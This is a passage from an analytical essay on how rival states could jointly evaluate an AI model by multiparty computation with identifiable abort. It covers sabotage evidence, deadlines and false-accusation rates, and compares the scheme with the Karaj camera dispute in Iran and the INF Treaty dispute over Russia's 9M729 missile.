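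The states then sign a fingerprint of the circuit, the software and the judge's program. If one state runs different software that produces a wrong message, the judge will name that state. A mistake in the agreed software is worse, because it could make an honest state's messages fail. Code for Rivinius's 2025 protocol is public, and the International Association for Cryptologic Research has reproduced its results, but reproducing results is not a security review. The states should also rehearse with dummy weights and cheat on purpose, to test the judge's program before a real dispute.

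Each state also registers its public signature key with the third government. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a 1996 paper from Sandia National Laboratories, recommends public-key authentication for monitoring by many countries. The states also need a rule for stolen keys, or State A could post a false share and then claim that a thief signed it. They could agree that each state is responsible for everything signed with its key until it reports the theft on the board.

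Finally, the commitments need public parameters that neither state has chosen. The states could derive them from a lottery draw that takes place after they have signed everything else.

### From the first triple to the masked score

When the offline phase begins, neither state has entered any weights or questions. Each posts encrypted random numbers and commitments, with proofs that they match. If State A tries to spoil a triple, its proof fails, and the failed proof carries State A's signature. State A achieves only a delay and learns none of State B's secrets.

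With the 2025 protocol, the judge can check the offline messages only after the states publish their keys at the end. A state that cheated in the offline phase could therefore waste a week of computation before anyone noticed.

Before entering an input, each state runs the judge's check on the offline phase and the joint encryption key, and enters nothing if the check fails. State A then posts its encrypted weights, and State B posts its encrypted questions. Decrypting these inputs takes both states' parts of the joint key, and the states use their parts only to decrypt the difference between each input and a random mask. Once they have the score, State A should destroy its part of the key, because if State B stole that part later, it could read the weights from an old copy of the board.

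Everyone can see if a state fails to post an input, but the encryption hides whether a posted input is a real model or noise.

In the online phase, the states open masked numbers, and the judge names State A if it posts a share that does not match its commitment. Checking the share against the commitment reveals nothing about the weights, because in an honest run State A would have posted the true share on the board anyway.

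An honest state's computer can also make a mistake. With commitments, the state can protect itself by running the judge's check on its own share before posting it. It cannot do this with tags, because checking a tag requires the hidden key.

With the 2025 protocol, a state could also refuse to publish its part of that key. The judge would name that state, which would not have seen the score.

### The last share

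The state that is last to post its share of the score can read the result first and then withhold its share. The judge would identify that state but could not recover the score.

The states cannot remove this advantage, but they can decide beforehand who gets it. If State B posts first, State A can see a bad score and withhold it. If State A posts first, it must reveal its share before it knows the score. State B could then withhold a score that clears State A and announce a worse one, but it could not support the claim, because the only share that fits its commitment gives the true score. State A should therefore post first when the run is meant to test its model. If the run tests a model from each state, State B can post first for its own model's score.

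The run can still be completed if the last share is late. The commitment stays on the board, so State B can post the share a month later and everyone can check it against the commitment. The third government can ask for the share before it blames anyone. A power failure no longer excuses State B if it still posts nothing after the power returns.

### Sabotage and evidence at each stage

| Stage | Sabotage | Evidence | Whom the judge names | What the evidence reveals |
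|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit and code | Running a different program to falsify messages | A message that fails the agreed check | The state that posted it | Nothing new; the circuit is already public |
| Signing keys | Disowning a signature | The registered key, with no earlier report of theft | The owner of the key | Nothing |
| Offline phase | Bad triple | A failed proof; in the 2025 protocol, a mismatch found at the audit | The state that posted it | Nothing about the inputs |
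| Inputs | False model or useless questions | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| Online phase | False share | A share that does not fit its commitment or tag | The state that posted it | At most a share of a masked number |
| Any stage | Silence | A gap on the board after the deadline | The state that was due to post, guilty or not | Nothing |
| Before the output (2025 protocol) | Refusing to publish the audit keys | A gap where the keys should be | The state that refused | Nothing; the score is still masked |
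| Output | Stopping after seeing the score | A gap where the last share should be | The state that was due to post last | Nothing to the judge, but the saboteur knows the score |

### Why a missing message is harder to judge

Although a signature proves what State A sent, it can't show that State A withheld a message. If State B shows the third government an empty inbox, State A may have sent nothing, or State B may have hidden what it received.

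Receipts narrow the dispute but do not settle it. Suppose each state signs a receipt for every message it receives, and State A has receipts for the first 4,311 rounds but none for round 4,312. Either State A did not send that message, or State B received it and refused to sign.

A bulletin board solves most of this problem, because both states and the judge can see that a message is missing. State A can also check whether its message has appeared and, if not, resend it by another route before the deadline. A blockchain could serve as the board, though Kondi and Ravi warn that it brings outside assumptions, delays and fees. If it added a block every 12 seconds, 10,000 rounds would take at least 33 hours.

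The board must hold the full messages, or a third party must confirm that it has a copy of each one. A model evaluation produces so much data that the states may want to post only a short fingerprint of each message and send the message itself privately. Without a third party's confirmation, State A could post the fingerprint and never send the message, and State B could not prove that it had received nothing.

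A neutral relay is simpler. It forwards each message and keeps a timestamped log, so the states don't have to publish anything. But the judge depends on that log. If State A says it sent a message and the relay says none arrived, State A has the same problem with the relay as it had with State B. The relay could give signed receipts, and State A could switch to another relay when a receipt doesn't arrive, but this protects State A only if the judge also accepts messages from the second relay.

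Several witnesses are safer than one relay. In an appendix, Kondi and Ravi sketch a protocol in which "helper" parties witness the messages but take no part in the computation. Tolerating t corrupt participants requires at least 2t + 1 participants in total, including helpers. A message becomes part of the record once there are t + 1 matching signed statements about it. Two states and one witness can therefore tolerate one corrupt participant, and a message needs two statements. State B cannot frame State A by itself, but it can with the witness's help.

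With three witnesses, it takes three statements, so a corrupt state and one corrupt witness would have only two between them. Kondi and Ravi's sketch assumes that fewer parties are corrupt than take part in the computation. With two states, that allows for only one corrupt party, so the sketch does not cover this case. Witnesses also add delay, because each message takes two rounds to reach them and they need another two to confirm what they received.

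The witnesses also prevent a state from rewriting the record later. A signature does not show when its owner made it. Kondi and Ravi warn that a corrupt sender could sign a different message after the run and have an accomplice present it to an auditor as the original.

### Deadlines

A board, a relay and a group of witnesses all need deadlines, but removing the deadlines does not help two states. In Civit and Guerraoui's protocol, which has none, a failure of correctness or privacy leaves evidence against at least n − 2t parties, where t must be less than a third of n. With two states, t is zero, so the evidence would have to implicate both. Such evidence cannot exist if only one state is corrupt, so the protocol would keep the result correct and the inputs private. But the corrupt state could stall it without being blamed.

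Short deadlines lead to false accusations, and long ones let a state stall without breaking the rules. With a deadline of one hour per round, a state that always posted in the last minute could stretch 10,000 rounds to almost 14 months.

The states could instead use something like a chess clock. Each round would have a deadline of ten seconds, and each state would also have a reserve of 72 hours for the whole run. A late message would use up some of the sender's reserve, and the judge would name a state only when its reserve was gone. Ten thousand rounds would then take at most about a week, and a state could have an outage of up to three days without being named. Longer waits should not make the inputs less protected, because the security proofs already allow a cheater to see the other party's message before sending its own.

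### How often an honest run would end in an accusation

Without such a reserve, even a very reliable network would produce false accusations. Suppose that in each round there is a one in 100,000 chance that a message from one of the states misses its deadline for an innocent reason. The chance that this happens at least once in 10,000 rounds is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%.

Almost one honest run in ten would therefore end with the judge naming an innocent state. A language model writes its tokens one after another, so a 100-token answer at 100 rounds per token reaches 10,000 rounds.

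| Rounds | Innocent miss in 1 of 100,000 rounds | Innocent miss in 1 of 10 million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | More than 99.99% | 9.5% |

How likely an accusation is to be false also depends on how common sabotage is. Suppose a state deliberately goes silent in ten of 1,000 runs, each lasting 10,000 rounds. At the higher rate of innocent misses, about 94 of the other 990 runs would also end in an accusation, so about nine in ten accusations would be false. At the lower rate, only about one honest run would end in an accusation, and about one accusation in 11 would be false.

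This does not contradict the proofs that the judge never names an honest party, because those proofs assume that every message arrives on time. State B could cut State A's connection to the board and let the judge blame State A for the missing message. If State A had a second, independent connection, and each failed in one round out of 100,000, both would fail together in one out of 10 billion, and the chance of a false accusation in 10,000 rounds would drop to one in a million. But a power failure at State A's data centre would stop both connections at once, so the real figure would be higher.

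For these reasons, the third government should treat a gap differently from a false share. Kondi and Ravi suggest a lighter penalty for silence, but only "up to a point", and the states would have to define that point. For example, they could treat a gap as a fault if the state that left it fills it within its reserve of time, and as a refusal otherwise.

### What a correct verdict leaves open

The judge's program identifies a signing key, and the registration connects that key to a state. Neither shows who used the key or why. A disloyal employee, a foreign hacker and a minister's order would all leave the same record, so State A could not prove from the board that someone had broken into its server.

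Kondi and Ravi discuss a similar case among institutions that already trust each other to some degree. These institutions can accept a break-in as the explanation for a failure, and once the party is named, its owner knows which machine to repair so that work can resume. Rival states would be less likely to believe that explanation. Holding each state responsible for its own key avoids the argument about who was controlling the machine, but it also gives other countries a reason to break in.

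The stage at which the run failed is weak evidence of motive. Neither state can know this run's score until they open the output, so an earlier failure cannot be a reaction to it. But State A can privately test its own model on similar questions, so it may expect a bad score before the run begins.

Entering a weaker model is safer for State A than sabotage, because the judge does not check inputs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists three difficulties when countries evaluate each other's models: making sure they test the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the tests effective. MPC addresses only the security of the process.

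*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved. These could show that the tested weights match those used in training or deployment, but existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. With MPC, the board at least holds an encrypted copy of what State A entered. State A could later open the encryption for inspectors so they could compare the weights with the deployed model, but this would reveal the weights to them.

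Better cryptography would not make the tests effective either. Model evaluation is still an early-stage science, so even a correct score for the right model may not settle the question the states care about.

### Who could judge

For a false share or a bad triple, it hardly matters who the judge is. Any government with a copy of the board can run the judge's program and get the same verdict. If the third government announced a different verdict, both states and anyone else with a copy could show it was wrong.

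The choice matters for missing messages because whoever controls the board or the clock can cause them. State A would not accept a close ally of State B in that role, and few governments may be neutral enough for both.

Arms control offers a way to avoid relying on a single trusted body. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, a 1988 paper from Sandia, describes one that the laboratory developed over nearly two decades. A "host" country has monitoring equipment on its territory, and a "monitor" receives the data, but neither trusts the other. The system links two or more authentication channels, and each participant has to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can forge data undetected unless all the parties collude. No part of the data has to stay secret from any participant, and outside arbiters can verify that the data are genuine.

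The Sandia paper covers data manipulation, such as forgery, alteration and retransmission, and assumes that the system for collecting the data already exists. Linked channels can therefore show that a message is authentic, but not why one is missing.

The states could use the same idea to choose the witnesses. Each would nominate one, and they would agree on a third. If State A and its own witness lied about a message, they would have two of the three statements they needed. The neutral witness would decide such disputes, but it could not by itself frame either state.

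State A may also want to limit the number of judges, because each judge gets a copy of A's encrypted weights and could keep it until someone breaks the encryption. A verdict is more convincing when many governments have checked it, but every extra copy adds to this risk. As a compromise, a small panel could hold the full record while everyone else sees only its fingerprint, so that the panel couldn't change the record later. Other governments would then have to trust the panel's verdict unless the panel gave them access to the record.

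### When to run the evaluation again

A verdict against State A does not reveal its model's score. If the states need the score to decide, for example, whether State A may deploy the model, finishing the run is often better than arguing about who stopped it.

With the 2022 protocol, the states may not have to start again. If State A posted a false share and called it a computer error, it could post the correct one and the judge could check it against the share's commitment. The protocol as written aborts instead, so the states would have to agree on this change beforehand and have someone prove it secure. Cohen and colleagues allow something similar in their signing protocol, where an "identifiable failure" stops one attempt and names the cheater, but the group can try again later, even with the cheater. With the 2025 protocol, the states can also wait for a late message. But if the audit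 finds a false share, the hidden key is already public, and they have to repeat the offline phase as well.

A full rerun gives both states a chance to change their inputs. State B could submit new questions and extract another 10 bits about the weights, and State A could enter a weaker model. To prevent this, the states could agree to reuse the encrypted inputs already on the board in every rerun. The rerun would then produce the score the first run would have produced, so it would reveal nothing more. The security proof covers a single run, so this rule would need its own proof.

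Reruns can also help distinguish sabotage from bad luck. In the example with 10,000 rounds, an innocent fault would lead the judge to name State A in about 4.8% of honest runs. If the faults were independent, the chance of this happening three runs in a row would be about 1 in 9,000. A bad cable could still cause all three failures, so the states should change the connection between attempts.

Identifying the saboteur matters more when a rerun cannot repair the damage. If State B sees the score and then withholds its last share, a rerun would only give it another chance to do the same. The third government should instead demand the missing share, which State B can post without revealing anything except the score.

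## How governments have disputed failed monitoring

There seems to be no public example of rival states evaluating an AI model together, so the closest evidence of how they would argue over a failed run comes from arms control. At Karaj in Iran, a recording disappeared from a camera that both sides had agreed to. The United States accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty but for years published almost none of its evidence.

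### The missing recording at Karaj

Under a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checked that Iran kept to the limits. Among other things, it monitored the production of rotor tubes and bellows, parts of the centrifuges that enrich uranium. A workshop at Karaj made these parts.

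The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped the inspections that went beyond its basic obligations. As a stopgap, Iran and the IAEA agreed that the agency's cameras would keep recording but that the recordings would stay in Iran. The IAEA would get them only if the parties restored the deal. After one extension, this arrangement was due to end on 24 June 2021.

On 23 June, an apparent sabotage attack hit the workshop. Iran blamed Israel and took down the IAEA's four cameras. The IAEA asked about them on 9 July and 12 August, but Iran did not offer to show them until 30 August. Inspectors saw them on 4 September, 73 days after the attack. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), one of a series of reports with that title, records that one camera was destroyed, another was badly damaged and two looked intact. The inspectors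 recovered the storage media from three cameras and sealed them without examining the contents. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were not among the remains, and the IAEA asked Iran to find them and explain their absence.

Iran's ambassador rejected the request in *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (GharibAbadi, 2021), a statement to the IAEA's board. He argued that the IAEA had no right to the recording because Iran had allowed it as a political choice. He also found it "regrettable and puzzling" that the agency wanted the remains of a sabotaged camera but took no position on the sabotage.

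Iran and the IAEA had issued a joint statement on 12 September, which the IAEA published in full. It allowed inspectors to service "the identified equipment" and replace the storage media, but it did not list the sites. Inspectors did this work everywhere else, but Iran turned them away from the Karaj workshop on 26 September. The IAEA said the refusal was contrary to the agreed terms. France, Germany and the United Kingdom also said jointly that Iran had not fully carried out the agreement (E3, 2021). *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* (Masterson, 2022) reports that Iran justified the refusal by citing its own investigation of the attack.

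Iran then suggested that a foreign power had hacked the cameras to help carry out the attack, but gave no evidence, according to Gambrell (2021), in *UN Watchdog Says Iran Will Allow New Cameras At Nuclear Site*. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the idea absurd and said that nobody could tamper with the cameras. But on 15 December the agency agreed to let Iranian security and judicial officials analyse a sample camera with inspectors present, as it reported that day. In return, Iran let it install new cameras before the end of the month. The United States had threatened to call a special board meeting if Iran did not give way by then.

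The missing recording remained unexplained after the deal. Two days later, Grossi said he doubted that the storage unit had simply vanished. Iran's atomic energy organisation insisted that the sabotage had destroyed it, a position the Iranian news agency Tasnim reported in *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site*. Six months later, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) recorded only that the incident had damaged equipment and that data had been lost.

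By then, the IAEA faced a larger gap in its monitoring. Masterson cites a Wall Street Journal report that the workshop had resumed work in August 2021, without cameras, and had made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges by mid-November. The IAEA said only that it could not be certain that Iran had produced nothing there before the new cameras arrived.

The new cameras stayed up for only a few weeks. Iran decided to move production to Esfahan, and on 22 January 2022 inspectors sealed the machines at Karaj and removed the cameras, according to an IAEA report from April 2022. In June, Iran ordered the removal of 27 cameras and other monitoring equipment that it had accepted under the 2015 deal. The IAEA (2023) concluded that it could no longer restore "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken account of what Iran had made and where it was. Even if Iran returned to the deal, inspectors would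 have to establish a new baseline.

Israel's attacks in June 2025 destroyed two buildings at the Karaj workshop, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In November 2026, Iran was still keeping inspectors out of all the bombed sites, Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran told the IAEA that monitoring talks could not proceed under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

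### What a public record would have settled

The cameras could have signed and encrypted their footage and sent it to a bulletin board outside Iran. Iran and the IAEA could each have held part of the decryption key, so that neither could watch the footage alone. This would have met Iran's condition that the agency see nothing until the parties restored the deal.

| Question | What the board would show |
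|---|---|
| What did the destroyed camera film before the attack? | The footage, if both sides agreed to decrypt it |
| When did each camera stop? | The time of its last message |
| Who took or destroyed the storage medium? | Nothing, but its loss would matter much less |
| Did someone hack the cameras? | Whether the footage had valid signatures, but not whether an intruder had also watched it |
| Who attacked the workshop? | Probably nothing |
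| Did Iran have to allow the recording? | Nothing; this is a legal question |
| What did the workshop make before the new cameras arrived? | Nothing |

The board would have helped most with the footage from before the attack. Iran could still have refused to use its part of the key, just as State B could withhold its last share of the score. But everyone would have known that the footage existed and that Iran was withholding it. Without the board, Iran could say there was nothing left to hand over.

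In the months after the attack, Iran openly refused access and gave reasons. A judge's program that identified Iran as the party blocking the monitoring would have added nothing, and Iran could have answered that it was the victim of an attack.

### An accusation without the evidence

The INF Treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) notes that the United States did not give details of the missile or of the evidence for the accusation, although American officials had seen worrying activity as early as 2008.

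Russia denied the violation and asked for more information. Dan Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, later said Russia was trying to find out how the United States had detected the missile. If he was right, every detail that made the accusation more convincing could also have helped Russia hide its next test. The United States told Russia more than it told the public, and by 2018 it had given Russia the names of companies involved in making the missile and the coordinates of the tests.

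In late 2017, the United States published the missile's Russian designation, 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said that it could not reach the banned range. A year later came what The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) calls the most detailed American description of the violation. According to Coats, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia had tested the missile in two ways:

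- From a fixed launcher, it flew well over 500 kilometres. The treaty allowed such tests for missiles intended for ships or aircraft.
- From a mobile launcher on the ground, the same missile flew less than 500 kilometres.

Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. Coats's statement contained no flight data that an outsider could check. Russia called the American claims fabrications and said the missile had flown less than 480 kilometres in a maximum-range test in September 2017.

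In January 2019, Russia offered to display the 9M729 missile and show that it could not fly far enough to break the treaty. In exchange, the United States would have to show that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the 9M729 and its launchers.

Russia displayed a launcher and a missile container. *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019) reports Russia's claim that the 9M729 was 53 centimetres longer than a similar permitted missile but had a range of 480 kilometres instead of 490. The United States and most of its NATO allies stayed away. American officials argued that nobody could judge a missile's range from its container, and SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, notes that it was unclear whether the container held a 9M729. The treaty's commission for such disputes had met in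 2016 and 2017 without progress. It did not meet in 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

A shared record could have tested the central claim without exposing a source. Suppose the treaty had required both sides to post encrypted data from every cruise missile test. They could then have used MPC to compute whether any type of missile had flown from a mobile ground launcher in one test and more than 500 kilometres in another, without revealing anything else about either side's missiles. The United States could have published the answer at once, because the evidence would have come from a record that Russia had helped to make.

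This would have worked only if Russia had entered all its tests and given the missile the same name each time. The United States would have needed its own intelligence to notice a missing test, and would again have had to choose between proving its case and protecting its source. The record also would not have settled Russia's counter-accusations about American armed drones, target missiles and launchers, which were partly about what the treaty covered.

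### Blame as a deterrent

The best argument for identifiable abort is that sabotage is more tempting when the saboteur can deny it. Coats believed that Russia had designed its tests to disguise the missile. If so, Russia cared about being caught, and a record that made hiding harder would have made cheating riskier. Publishing the missile's name led Russia to stop denying that the missile existed. With a public record, the accuser can produce its proof on the first day, before the other state has years to deploy what it is hiding.

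Karaj offers some support for this view. Iran gave way on the new cameras two weeks before the deadline for a special board meeting, which suggests that it wanted to avoid formal blame. But Iran also got to examine a camera and was negotiating over the whole nuclear deal at the time, so it is hard to say how much the threat contributed. The threat also concerned access that Iran was openly refusing, so nobody needed proof of the refusal.

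Neither dispute can show how often provable blame deters cheating, because a state that is deterred leaves no dispute to study. Neither case tested a cryptographic proof, and in both the accused state could expect some supporters to take its side whatever the evidence. A false share signed by State A would be harder to explain away than a missing memory card. A gap on the board would be much more like Karaj, so a careful saboteur would leave a gap rather than post a false share.

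### A finished test without a culprit

The IAEA's priorities at Karaj suggest that finishing the evaluation may matter more than finding the culprit. The agency kept asking about the missing storage unit, but in December it accepted a deal that left the question open and got the cameras running again. It needed to know how many centrifuge parts Iran was making, and learning who had taken the storage unit would not have given it that number. Two states that need to know whether a model is dangerous are in a similar position.

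On this view, the states should choose a method that is hard to stop, even if it produces weaker evidence about who tried to stop it. They could give the weights and the questions to a trusted third party, or load them into protected hardware in a neutral country. Once both inputs were handed over, neither state could block the result by ceasing to respond, and the machine could send the score to both. The test would also run at close to ordinary speed, whereas MPC on a large model might take months.

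The protected hardware could be a trusted execution environment of the kind discussed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, if its chip could withstand a state's attacks. Such an environment can prove which program it ran, but not who cut its power partway through, so the states would still need an independent log and rules for missing messages.

Karaj also shows the risk of keeping trusted equipment on one side's territory. The host controlled access to the cameras, removed them after an attack and then claimed they had helped the attackers. Moving the machine to a neutral country would avoid some of these problems, and a second machine in another country could finish the test if the first one failed. But every copy of State A's weights is another target for thieves, so State A may refuse the arrangement. MPC is worth the extra effort mainly when no machine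 or third party is acceptable to both states.

### Intelligence and interest

Sceptics can argue that governments would pay little attention to either kind of machine, because a state can usually find a reason to leave an agreement and can overlook a failed run if it wants to stay. The United States reached its conclusion about the 9M729 from its own intelligence and saw no point in attending Russia's display. Russia kept to its denial after Coats described the tests. GharibAbadi was unusually frank about Iran's position, telling the board that any decision about the recordings would rest only on "political considerations".

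NATO's reaction supports this argument. In June 2019, its defence ministers called on Russia to return to compliance, although the public had seen no flight data. They evidently did not need a proof that anyone could check. Likewise, an ally of State A might accept its story about a power failure, while an ally of State B would call it sabotage before the judge had the full record.

The sceptics are probably right about the two rivals and their close allies. Their argument is weaker for governments that have no intelligence of their own and no strong reason to favour either side. In the INF dispute, such governments had to decide whom to believe without being able to check the American account or see inside the Russian container. A signed false share would have given them evidence they could check themselves, but it would have mattered only if they had some say in what happened next. The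 IAEA's board could at least censure Iran, while the INF Treaty's commission could do little more than let the two sides repeat their accusations. The states would have to agree before the run on what the third government may do with a verdict.
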